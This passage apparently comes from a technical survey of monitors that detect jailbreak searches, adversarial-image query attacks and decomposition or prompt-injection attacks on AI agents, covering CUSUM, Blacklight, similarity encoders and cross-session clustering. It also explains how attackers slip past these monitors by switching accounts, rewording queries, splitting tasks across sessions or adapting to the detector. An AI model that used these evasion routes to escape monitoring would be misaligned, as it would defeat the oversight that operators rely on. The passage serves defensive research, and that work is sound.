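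About 120 of those 3,500 queries belong to the search, compared with 18 when there is no cover. The attacker can therefore make nearly seven times as many search queries before the alarm, but has to send 28 cover queries for each one.

The defender doesn't know in advance how much cover an attacker will use. Xie and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. The generalised likelihood ratio method calculates the evidence for every possible kind of attack and uses the largest result, while the mixture method takes a weighted average of the results.

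A simple version of the first runs three sums at once, for shares of 30%, 10% and 2%. Three sums give three chances of a false alarm, so the defender has to raise h by about ln 3, or 1.1, to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same. This delays detection of the attacker without cover by only one or two queries.

### What can invalidate the false-alarm guarantee

The figure of a million honest queries assumes that 1% of honest queries fall in the band. If the true share is 10%, perhaps because the service has signed up a toxicology laboratory, the sum drifts upward for honest users, and a typical account would set off a false alarm within a few hundred queries.

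The figure also holds only if honest queries are independent. In the previous section's population with students, 1% of honest queries fall in the band, but all of them come from toxicology students, who each send half their queries there. A student's sum therefore rises by 1.53 per query and reaches the alarm threshold after about nine queries, twice as fast as an attacker's.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the change to look for in a stream of interactions may be in how each score depends on the earlier ones. Xie and colleagues describe a form of CUSUM for this, which conditions both probabilities in the ratio on everything the user has sent so far. In the population with students, an honest user with one query in the band must be a student, so the next query has a 50% chance of falling there too. If it does, it adds ln(0.30/0.50) = −0.51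 to the sum, slight evidence against an attack. Students would rarely raise an alarm, but detecting an attacker whose first query fell in the band would take nearly 130 queries instead of 18.

CUSUM also needs all of an attacker's queries in one stream. With h at 13.8, the alarm requires at least five queries in the band, because four add up to only 13.6. An attacker who switches accounts after every fourth query would never set it off, unless the defender combined accounts, for example by summing the highest scores in a cluster of them. Some attacks also leave too little evidence to accumulate. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), CUSUM applied to conversations missed 88% of successful jailbreaks.

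### Trends, spread and the user's own past

The order of the scores can reveal a search that barely enters the band, such as the earlier one whose scores climbed in equal steps. If honest users' scores come in random order and no two are equal, the chance that n scores in a row each exceed the last is 1/n!, which is one in six for three scores, one in 120 for five and one in 3.6 million for ten. Corll's formula adds its bonus for rising scores after only three, which is weak evidence if the scores vary a lot.

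When an attacker searches by halving, the scores may not rise steadily, but the jumps between queries shrink. In the earlier example with the very confident classifier, the raw value *z* moved by 12.5, 6.25, 3.13, 1.56, 0.78 and then 0.39. Six numbers in random order would be in descending order once in 720 times on average. A defender who compared only the average score of an attacker's queries with that of other users would miss this pattern.

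Risk scores also rise over the course of recorded attack conversations. *THRD* (2026), a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks, rates the risk of each turn. At the first turn, 49% of attacks are rated between 2 and 3, and 37% between 3 and 4. The share rated 4 or higher is 69% at the second turn and rises to 85% and then 92% at later turns. Part of this rise may occur because each rating takes earlier turns into account.

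Scores can also rise steadily in innocent conversations, such as when a student starts with a general question about poisons and asks for more and more detail. The defender has to measure how often this happens before treating a rise as evidence of an attack.

Comparing users' scores with their own past scores avoids some of these false alarms. Suppose the home cook has sent 97 queries, and the next three get the three highest scores of the 100. If the cook's behaviour has not changed and the queries are independent, the probability of this is one in 161,700, because there are 161,700 ways to choose three queries out of 100. The calculation uses only the ranking of the scores, so it works even if the classifier is poorly calibrated. A student whose queries have often scored between 0.60 and 0.80 would not stand out by sending three more that score in that range.

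Queries in the same conversation usually aren't independent, so comparing the highest score from each conversation would be safer. Even then, scores may rise for a harmless reason, such as a cook starting to write a crime novel. A new account has no history to compare with, and an attacker can send borderline questions for weeks until they look normal for that account.

### What counts as early

Detection delays like those Brown and colleagues report must be compared with the number of turns or queries the attack needs to succeed. An alarm after 18 queries is early for an attack that needs 225, as RayS did against the commercial image detector, but too late for one that needs ten.

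The share of attacks in which the alarm comes before the first success is more useful than comparing the average delay with the average attack length, because some attacks succeed early by luck. Suppose the average delay is 18 queries and each query has the same small chance of success. If attacks take 100 queries on average, the probability of at least one success in the first 18 is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or 17%. If attacks take 20 queries on average, it is 60%, although the average delay is still shorter than the average attack.

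Even that share needs to be compared with chance, because an alarm that goes off at random has many chances to do so during a long attack. The AI Security Institute's automated search needed about 660,000 queries to succeed against one company's safeguards. A random alarm that went off once per million queries on average would go off before the attack succeeded in 48% of attacks of that length.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) includes such random alarms in a procedure for testing monitors that read a model's reply as it appears. The procedure fixes the alarm threshold on separate data, then records whether the first alarm comes before or after the failure begins. The paper tests this on replies that get stuck repeating themselves, not on misuse.

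Large differences between the monitors did not show up in AUROC, a common measure of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed reply scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It was above 0.96 for probes at every layer of one model, yet the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the tokens just before the repetition as the probe at the worst. A rule based only on the reply's length had an almost perfect AUROC, although it could give no warning because it reacted only once the reply had reached its maximum length. The probes' median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition on two of the three models tested, and after it on the third.

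*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. It defines the *detection lead* as the turn at which the model first gives a harmful answer minus the turn at which the alarm goes off. Its monitor applies CUSUM to risk scores and simulates how the conversation might continue. On three collections of conversations, the monitor's average lead was 1.06 to 1.20 turns. Five guard models that judged each turn separately had negative leads, so on average their alarms came after the first harmful answer.

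On the main collection, removing the simulation cut that lead from 1.11 to 0.53 turns, while removing CUSUM increased it to 1.49. CUSUM was useful because it reduced false positives by requiring more evidence before the monitor raised an alarm. Without it, the false positive rate per conversation rose from 7.9% to 13.8%.

This version of the running sum may not suit longer records. It subtracts the average score for a turn in an innocent conversation from each turn's score, so an innocent user's sum has no tendency to fall. Because the sum also can't go below zero, random fluctuations gradually push it up. This matters little in conversations of about five turns, but over months of an account's history it would eventually cause a false alarm.

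### A benchmark that scores the timing of flags

Yan and colleagues give credit for any alarm raised before the harmful answer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also penalises alarms that come too soon. Its benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In some transcripts, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, which the paper calls a decomposition attack. In others, an outsider hides instructions in a document or message that the agent reads, which is known as a prompt injection.

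The monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls in the *harm window*. The window starts when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript with messages numbered 0 to 71, the window runs from message 25, where the agent agrees to send a fraudulent email, to message 68, where it sends stolen passwords to the attacker.

The table gives results for four monitors that all use the same language model, with a false positive rate of at most 10% per conversation.

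| What the monitor judges | Decomposition attacks flagged | First flag in the window | Injections flagged | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The requests so far, taken together | 96% | 17% | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| The agent's current action, given the conversation so far | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious passages picked out from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

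The monitor that judged the requests flagged the most decomposition attacks but had the worst timing. It couldn't meet the limit on false alarms for injections, because even its strictest setting flagged 63% of innocent conversations. These timing figures are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they tested on. Choosing them on separate data lowered the share of well-timed flags on decomposition attacks by about 12 percentage points on average.

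Nearly all the badly timed flags on decomposition attacks were early. When Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them, many were reactions to preparatory steps, and only one had nothing harmful before it. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points. Many of these early flags may be correct for an operator who wants a warning. The start of the window is also uncertain, because language models chose it for the decomposition attacks. In a check of 40 transcripts, two models picked the same message only 67.5% of the time.

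The benchmark counts a flag as a false positive if the agent refuses as soon as the first harmful step comes up. With most of the language models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of such conversations. These flags are errors for a monitor meant to stop harmful actions. But most attempts in a query-based attack fail, so a request that the model refused may be part of the evidence.

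A search for a way past a classifier therefore needs a different window, from the first query to the last query before the search succeeds. An alarm before the search begins counts as a false alarm, even if the account's owner later turns out to be an attacker.

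## Can a search be recognised by how alike its queries are?

Most of the alarms described so far depend on the classifier's scores. A defender can also recognise a search by how similar its queries are, because the attacker usually sends many small variations of one input. This is clearest in attacks on image classifiers, where the attacker wants the final picture to look like the original. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that consecutive queries in attacks on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than two pictures chosen at random. A defender who stores past queries can compare each new one with them and raise an alarm when too many are alike.

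### How the 2019 detector works

Chen and colleagues introduced stateful detection of adversarial images in 2019. Their detector first has to measure how alike two pictures are. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly, since moving a picture slightly to one side changes most of its pixel values while leaving it looking the same. The detector therefore uses an encoder, a neural network that turns the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture into 256 numbers, called its encoding. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce

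loss = ‖a − a′‖² + max(0, m² − ‖b − c‖²)

where a and a′ are the encodings of a picture and an altered copy of it, for example a rotated or brightened one, and b and c are the encodings of two different pictures. The first term pulls the copies together. The second pushes different pictures apart until the distance between them reaches the margin m, which Chen and colleagues set to √10.

For each new query, the detector finds the k most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances to the new one. If the average is below a fixed limit, it raises an alarm. This invented example uses k = 3, a limit of 1.0 and encodings of only two numbers.

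| Query | Attacker's encoding | Ordinary user's encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 3.0) | (2.0, 3.0) |
| 2 | (2.1, 3.0) | (7.0, 1.0) |
| 3 | (2.0, 3.2) | (4.0, 8.0) |
| 4 | (1.9, 3.0) | (9.0, 6.0) |
| Average distance from query 4 to the others | 0.17 | 6.1 |

The detector cannot compare a query with three others until the fourth query arrives. It then flags the attacker but not the ordinary user.

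Chen and colleagues used k = 50. An honest user may well send two or three similar pictures but rarely sends 51, so a large k allows a higher distance limit without more false alarms, but no alarm can come before the 51st query. Chen and colleagues set the limit so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would raise an alarm if all of them arrived as queries in random order.

After an alarm, the operator bans the account and clears its stored queries. The operator can delay the ban by a random number of queries so that the attacker can't easily tell which query set off the alarm.

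In tests, the natural evolution strategies attack without scores needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both attacks set off about one alarm per 51 queries. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* that this is the highest possible rate, because a detector that clears its store after each alarm needs k + 1 new queries for the next one. They also found the detector effective against adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker makes an image classifier do another job, such as sorting medical images, to avoid paying to train a classifier for it.

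Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector by disguising the queries. The most effective disguise still set off 97 alarms in an average of 13,400 queries, or one alarm per 138. A simpler version without the encoder, which compared pixels directly, raised only 12 alarms against the same attack.

A customer querying Google's image service at the maximum rate of 1,800 a minute would send 10.8 million queries in 100 hours. Storing their encodings would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost Google about $0.14 a month at the prices of the time.

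The defence works only if new accounts are difficult or expensive to get, since each one allows about 50 queries before detection. It also works only if the attacker wants to alter one particular picture. The classifier in the study was 92% accurate, so an attacker who wanted any misclassified picture could send unrelated ones and expect an error after about 13, without the queries resembling each other. A jailbreaker who keeps trying new ideas without refining any of them would also send queries too different for the defence to detect.

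### Blacklight and the shared store

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to work without knowing who sent a query. It keeps a short fingerprint of every picture from every user in one store and compares each new picture's fingerprint with all of them. Spreading a search over many accounts doesn't help the attacker, because the pictures still resemble each other.

To make a fingerprint, Blacklight rounds the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, to steps of 50, removing many tiny changes. It then puts all the values in a row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs for a CIFAR-10 picture. A hash function converts each run, together with a secret number, into a random-looking number that nobody can feasibly turn back into pixels. Blacklight keeps the 50 highest of these numbers as the fingerprint.

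The same picture always produces the same fingerprint. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so most of the 50 numbers stay the same. An attacker who doesn't know the secret number can't work out which runs ended up in the fingerprint.

Blacklight flags a picture if more than 25 of its 50 numbers match those of any stored picture. This rule sharply separates similar pictures from different ones. If each number independently had a 20% chance of matching, more than 25 would match in about one in two million comparisons. If the chance were 80%, 25 or fewer would match in about one in 480,000.

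Fingerprints also make comparison fast enough to run on every query. Comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes, while checking a fingerprint against 100,000 stored ones took a few milliseconds. A fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, so a million fit in less than two gigabytes.

On CIFAR-10, the 2019 detector raised its first alarm after 52 to 54 queries. Blacklight raised its first alarm after 2 to 6 queries for four of the five attacks and after 28 for the Boundary Attack. Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign test images.

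Blacklight rejects each flagged query instead of banning the account, so an honest user loses only one answer to a false alarm. With these rejections, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. Between 78% and 100% succeeded against the 2019 detector, but this comparison assumes that the attacker can replace banned accounts for free. The 2019 detector also flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, largely because its design allowed at most one alarm per 51 queries, or just under 2%.

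Blacklight empties its store about once a day to save space. An attacker could stop after each rejection and wait for the store to empty, but Li and colleagues calculated that the fastest attack they tested would then take about three years.

Blacklight's developers also tested it on much shorter attacks by keeping only a few evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected at least 89% of attacks of each kind. With ten left, it detected 48% of Boundary Attacks and 31% of attacks that used natural evolution strategies without seeing the model's scores. A very efficient attacker could therefore finish before any two queries were similar enough to match.

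### Judging a whole family of queries

Blacklight looks for one close match. The system in *Query Provenance Analysis* instead links each new query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and scores the whole group of linked queries by adding up the similarities along the links. A detector that flags single matches above 0.80 would miss thirty queries joined by links of 0.60, although their 29 links add up to 17.4. It would also flag two harmless photographs that match at 0.90, whose total is only 0.90.

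A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals, and a small neural network then examines the shape of each one. An attacker sends many queries clustered around one picture, then moves a step and does the same around the next, which gives the group a regular, branching shape. Similar pictures from honest users tend to form looser groups. In one set of tests, removing the network raised the false positive rate per query from about zero to 5.3%.

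The network processes only groups of more than 15 queries, so this detector raised its first alarm later than Blacklight did in the same tests, after an average of 20 queries compared with 5. But it flagged 96% of all attack queries, compared with 71% for Blacklight, and its false positive rate was 0.04% per query.

The new detector's advantage was much larger when honest users' pictures resembled each other. The researchers sent every frame of 100 face videos as a separate query. Blacklight flagged 32% of the frames, and the new detector flagged 0.23%. Blacklight's rate of under 0.1% on unrelated pictures is therefore a poor guide to how often it would flag a customer who submits video frames.

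Results for the same detector can also vary widely between versions of an attack. Li and colleagues reported that Blacklight flagged 95% of Boundary Attack queries on ImageNet when the attacker wanted one specific wrong label. *Query Provenance Analysis*, a later study, reports 3% for an attacker who accepted any wrong label.

### A better encoder

In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) returned to comparing single pairs of queries and tried to improve the encoder. They took CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions, and trained it further to give altered copies of a picture nearly the same encoding. Some copies contained changes designed to fool the encoder, so it also learned to resist those. Like Blacklight, the detector compares each query with queries from all users.

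The detector raised an alarm after an average of 2.7 queries across seven attacks and five image datasets. The first query in most attacks is the unaltered image, so the detector usually recognised the first or second altered copy.

The detector can answer a flagged query by repeating the answer it gave to the earlier, similar picture, instead of rejecting the query. The attacker then learns nothing new, while an honest user who sends almost the same photograph twice still gets a reasonable answer. This would be riskier for a chatbot, because its answer to one user may be wrong for another or contain private information.

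Wang and colleagues did not measure a false positive rate, though they argue that natural pictures differ enough from one another to keep it low. Without that measurement, the short detection delay is hard to interpret, because a detector that flagged every query after the first would catch every attack at the second query.

The encodings take up about as much space as Blacklight's fingerprints. A service with a million users who each send 100 pictures would need 191 gigabytes to store the encodings, or half that if it stored the numbers less precisely. Comparing one picture with a million others took less than three milliseconds on a graphics card.

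The table compares the four detectors. The delays in the first two rows come from the same tests on CIFAR-10, and the others come from different tests.

| Detector | Compares a query with those of | Response | Average queries before the alarm | False positive rate per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The same account | Bans the account | 52 to 54 | 0.1%, by design |
| Li and colleagues | All users | Rejects the query | 2 to 28 | Under 0.1% |
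| *Query Provenance Analysis* | All users | Rejects the query | 20 | 0.04% |
| Wang and colleagues | All users | Repeats an earlier answer | 2.7 | Not measured |

Some attacks are short enough for these differences to matter. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Square Attack needed only 17 queries on average to succeed against an undefended model. The 2019 detector would usually raise its alarm too late to stop such an attack, and even a delay of 20 queries would often be too long.

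### The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms

A detector with a looser similarity limit catches more attack queries but also flags more legitimate ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper bound on the share of attack queries that a similarity detector can catch at a given false positive rate.

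Their theorem assumes that the attacker takes a natural picture made up of d numbers and adds to each number random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation β. The detector encodes pictures and flags two as similar if their encodings are within a distance τ of each other. Encoding multiplies the distance between any two pictures by a factor between K_L and K_U. The probability of a false positive, where the encodings of two natural pictures fall within τ of each other, is α. M is the average distance between two natural pictures before encoding.

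The proof has two steps. To catch an attack query, the detector needs the encodings of the original and the altered picture to be within τ. Since the encoder shrinks distances by a factor of K_L at most, the noise can't be longer than τ/K_L. The defender would like a large τ for this reason, but the false positive rate limits it. By Markov's inequality, the share of natural pairs more than τ/K_U apart is at most their average distance M divided by τ/K_U. At least a share 1 − α of the pairs must escape the alarm, so τ can't exceed K_U M/(1 − α). Together, these give

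share of attack queries caught ≤ P(length of the noise ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − α)).

The bound falls when the attacker adds more noise and rises when the defender accepts more false positives, but it is too loose to be very informative about real attacks. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so the noise has length of about √3,072 × β, or 55β. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, natural pictures are 15 apart on average, and the encoder preserves all distances. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the bound drops noticeably below 100% only when β is about 0.27, which is enough noise to obscure the picture. Li and colleagues' measurements show that real attack queries are much closer together than this noise would make them.

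Hooda and colleagues also give a simpler model, in which the detector rounds every number to the nearest whole number and looks for exact matches. Each natural picture lies near its own whole-number point. An attack query escapes if the noise changes even one of the rounded numbers. If the picture starts exactly at its whole-number point, the chance that none of them changes is

(2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d

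where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. With 100 numbers and β = 0.2, this is 29%, so a detector with almost no false positives could catch at most about 29% of such queries. The formula printed in the paper uses the chance that every rounded number changes, although one is enough for the query to escape. It still gives a valid upper bound, but in this example the bound is practically 100%.

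The paper's experiments are more informative than its theorems. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA, a 2023 detector with a different kind of fingerprint, on samples of up to a million pictures. Catching more attack queries always meant more false positives, and the trade-off became worse as the noise increased. More noise also made the estimated gradient less useful, so an attacker who makes the queries less alike searches more slowly.

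The theorem defines a false positive for one pair of pictures, but a real detector compares each query with its entire store. If one honest pair in a million matches and the store holds a million queries, a new honest query has a 63% chance of at least one match, assuming independence. A false positive rate measured with 10,000 stored pictures may therefore greatly understate the rate for a service that stores millions. Keeping a separate store for each account reduces accidental matches, but the detector then can't link queries that an attacker spreads across several accounts.

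### Attacks adjusted to these defences

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found that adjusting attacks to these defences raised the attacks' success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

Two of the later detectors did much better against the same adjusted attacks. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, six such attacks on four image datasets succeeded 4% of the time on average against its detector, compared with 78% against Blacklight. In one recorded attack, no single match between queries was close enough to set off an alarm, but the total for the group of queries was high enough. The detector did worst against Square Attack on CIFAR-10, which succeeded 20% of the time, sometimes within ten queries, before the group was large enough to judge.

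Wang and colleagues report that none of the six adjusted attacks succeeded against their detector on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and that it raised an alarm after 2.9 queries on average. They also tested attackers who knew the encoder completely and tried to fool it while attacking the classifier. The detector still flagged these attacks within the first five queries.

These results come from each defence's own designers. Li and colleagues had also tested Blacklight against attackers who knew how it worked, and it had passed. The neural network in *Query Provenance Analysis* learned from examples of the same six basic attacks that the researchers later used to test it, and Feng and colleagues had developed their adjustments for older defences. The tests are good evidence that the newer detectors withstand the attacks of 2023, but an attack designed for them might do better.

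### From pictures to prompts

Searches for jailbreaks can also consist of many similar queries. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes automated attacks that take a rejected prompt and send one slightly changed version after another.

The defence in the 2025 paper uses this pattern without raising an alarm. It rewrites prompts before they reach the model and trains the rewriter further on each new attempt by an attacker, so that the model keeps refusing minor variations of prompts it has already refused. According to the paper, a long run of similar prompts could push this training too far in one direction.

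Blacklight's fingerprints would be easy to apply to text, since programmers had already used similar ones to find copied source code and spam. But rewording a query can change them. The question "Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix?" contains five runs of three consecutive words. Replacing "dangerous" with "unsafe" leaves two unchanged. "What cleaning products should never go together?" asks for the same thing but shares none of the original five runs.

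A jailbreaker can vary queries much more than an attacker on an image classifier, who normally has to keep the changes too small to notice, because a jailbreaker only has to preserve the meaning of the request. Li and colleagues' tests on images suggest that this freedom could make a search harder to detect. When they allowed attackers to change CIFAR-10 pictures four times as much, Blacklight's detection rate for the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack fell from 100% to 40%. Requiring 15 matching numbers instead of 25 raised the detection rate to 95% for the Boundary Attack but didn't improve it for HopSkipJumpAttack, and the false positive rate rose to 0.74% per query.

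An encoder that represents meaning would match all three questions about cleaners with each other, but also with the same question from thousands of honest people. Strangers often ask a chatbot the same thing, whereas they almost never upload nearly identical photographs by chance. A store of queries shared by all users would therefore produce many false matches for common questions.

Comparing prompts only within an account avoids this, but some honest users also send many similar prompts. A company might put each customer's message inside the same long set of instructions and send thousands of nearly identical texts a day. The operator could compare only the customers' messages if it can separate them from the instructions. People also reword questions after an unhelpful answer, and a student might reword one because the classifier blocked it.

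### Using similarity and scores together

Similarity and near-threshold scores tend to miss different attacks and to accuse different honest users. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.80.

| Sender | Queries | Scores | Similarity alarm | Near-threshold alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker trying to overcome the model's refusals | 30 rewordings of one request | 0.10 to 0.25 | Yes | No |
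| Attacker trying unrelated disguises | 30 prompts with little in common | 0.70 to 0.79 | No | Yes |
| Company using a fixed set of instructions | Thousands of nearly identical prompts | 0.01 to 0.05 | Yes | No |
| Toxicology student rewording a blocked question | 8 versions of the question | 0.72 to 0.81 | Yes | Yes |

The first attacker's scores are far from the threshold, so the operator can detect the search only by how similar its queries are. The second attacker's prompts look unrelated, but the operator can link them by their scores. If the operator acts only when both alarms go off, it misses both attackers and accuses the student. If it acts on either alarm, it catches both attackers but also accuses the company and the student.

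Adding up evidence, as CUSUM does, would be more flexible. In the earlier example, a query in the near-threshold band was 30 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. Suppose 40% of attack queries and 1% of honest ones closely resemble an earlier query, a ratio of 40. If the two signals are independent for both kinds of user, a query that shows both is 1,200 times as likely to come from an attacker. Two such queries would set off the CUSUM alarm.

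But the signals may not be independent, because people tend to reword the questions that the system has trouble with. Suppose 50% of honest queries in the band are rewordings of earlier ones, while still only 40% of attack queries in the band are. A query that shows both signals is then only 24 times as likely to come from an attacker, which is weaker evidence than the score alone. An operator would need to measure how often the two signals occur together in honest traffic before combining them.

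The image detector by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, combines query similarity with the classifier's probabilities. However, it compares the probabilities only within groups of similar queries, so it can't connect queries that look unrelated. No published study appears to have combined similarity with near-threshold scores for prompts, or used scores to link queries that a similarity detector would miss.

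## Can weak signals be joined across sessions and accounts?

An operator that adds up evidence one account at a time can miss an attacker who uses many accounts. In the CUSUM example, an attacker who changed accounts after every fourth query never set off the alarm because the operator had all the scores but kept a separate sum for each account.

Real operations can involve thousands of accounts. *Inference-Layer Security* (Keifer Lee, 2026), a study of how to detect abuse of AI services, cites Anthropic's disclosure that three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from its model Claude. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each.

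An operator can link accounts that seem to be run by the same people. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, suggest using payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens and IP addresses, which are harder to acquire in large numbers than user names. But these identifiers can link strangers. If a university's toxicology students share an IP address, an operator that adds up scores by address would mistake them for a single, highly suspicious person.

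The operator can also link queries by their content, regardless of who sent them, as Blacklight does with pictures. Brown and colleagues do this for requests to AI agents, and their monitor also uses scores too low to trigger a refusal.

### How the online monitor works

The monitor is "online" in the sense that it processes each request as it arrives, in five steps.

1. A language model reads the request together with the conversation so far and gives it a score from 0 to 1.
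2. An encoder computes the text's encoding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The monitor compares the encoding with the centre of every existing cluster, which is a group of related requests from any number of accounts. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores the request and its score, skips exact copies and ranks its entries by score.
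5. If the evidence is strong enough, a second language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses it.

A request can trigger the last step if its own score is high but not high enough for a refusal. It can also do so if the *k* highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set total and at least *k* earlier entries are above a minimum score. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review even if the monitor would have allowed each request on its own.

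This invented example uses only the second condition. The refusal threshold is 0.80, *k* is 3, the minimum score is 0.50, and the total needed for a review is 1.80. One attacker controls accounts A to D.

| Query | Sender | Score | Cluster | Sum of the three highest earlier scores in the cluster | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account A | 0.62 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | Home cook | 0.04 | 2 | 0 | No |
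| 3 | Account B | 0.71 | 1 | 0.62 | No |
| 4 | Account C | 0.58 | 1 | 1.33 | No |
| 5 | Account D | 0.55 | 1 | 1.91 | Yes |
| 6 | Toxicology student | 0.52 | 1 | 1.91 | Yes |

The attacker's query in the fifth row goes to the second model even though its score is well below 0.80 and account D has no history. The student's question also goes there because of what other people sent earlier. The second model may still allow the student's question. Its instructions are to treat scores as hints, not proof, and to give more weight to a pattern that recurs across sessions than to repetition within one.

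This rule works poorly for popular topics because the total, unlike a running sum of likelihood ratios, doesn't fall when innocent requests arrive. Suppose 1% of innocent requests on some topic score at least 0.60, which is high enough for three of them to trigger a review. If the requests are independent, a cluster of 100 innocent requests has an 8% chance of containing at least three, and a cluster of 1,000 has a 99.7% chance. Once a cluster contains three, the second model has to read every new request in it.

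Clustering reduces the computation needed for each search. If a million stored requests form 5,000 clusters, the monitor makes 5,000 comparisons for each new request instead of a million. In Brown and colleagues' tests, response times stayed close to those of an ordinary monitor for about 99% of requests. The second model caused most of the delay in the remaining requests.

### Results on simulated traffic

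In the attacks used for these tests, one AI model divided a forbidden cybersecurity task into ordinary-looking jobs and gave each to a separate agent. A standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught only about 20% of these attacks. At the same settings, it caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation.

Brown and colleagues hid the harmful conversations among 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, taken from recordings of agents doing programming and web tasks. One mixture had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. The ordinary monitor and the new one both used the language model GPT-4.1 mini.

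| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With memory | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows show the benefit most clearly. The ordinary monitor had to interrupt about twice as many harmless conversations as the new one to catch 85% of attacks. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the new monitor also checks some requests a second time.

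An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request in it, even a late one. At the setting that caught 85% of attacks, the delay in the slowest cases was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3%. The calculation counts a missed attack's full length as its delay, so the improvement may come partly from missing fewer attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

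The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. Real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack, so a larger share of their alarms would also be false. Some of their customers are professional security testers, whose legitimate requests would resemble the attacks more closely than most of the recorded programming and web tasks did.

### Jailbreak attempts that recurred

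Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs, and they could see the scores and the clusters.

In earlier versions, related requests were sometimes split among neighbouring clusters, none of which contained enough evidence, so the final version checks a set of related clusters. Ambiguous entries also stayed in memory too long and caused many false alarms. The final version therefore passes only the highest-scoring entries, without duplicates, to the second model.

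Brown and colleagues designed the monitor for divided tasks and were surprised that it also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts. The testers had reused variants of the same prompts in new sessions, sometimes under new user IDs, so the second model could read several versions side by side. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when more related text had accumulated in other sessions. The share flagged also rose as earlier text in the same conversation grew from under 2,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 8,000, but it did not rise further beyond that.

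This is good evidence that earlier attempts can help a defender recognise later ones from other accounts. But six people attacking one monitor for two months probably repeat themselves more than independent attackers would. The results also don't show how often the monitor flagged a jailbreak search before its first success.

### Split-up tasks and searches

Splitting up a task leaves different traces from searching for a jailbreak. An attacker who splits up a task wants every request to succeed. Each request asks for a different part, so the wording varies, and all the scores can be low. A search for a jailbreak leaves blocks, refusals, similar versions of one request and perhaps scores near the threshold.

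An attacker can get a model to do a task it would otherwise refuse by splitting the task into parts. Isak and Dressman tested nine models on two forbidden tasks and counted a run as a success if the replies covered at least half of a checklist. On average, 18.7% of runs succeeded when one prompt contained the whole task, 26% when the parts came one after another in one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. A few models showed no such increase.

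Brown and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's programming agent against thirty targets and split the work into small tasks. Anthropic later recognised the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. A count of near-threshold scores might have found nothing, because the individual requests looked harmless.

Besides Isak and Dressman and Lee, two other studies from 2026 combine signals over several sessions. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) links requests without information about who sent them. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares ways of remembering what people have sent to an agent. The table gives each study's main result, but the percentages can't be used to rank the methods because the data and units differ.

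| Study | What the method stores | What it judges | Test data | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
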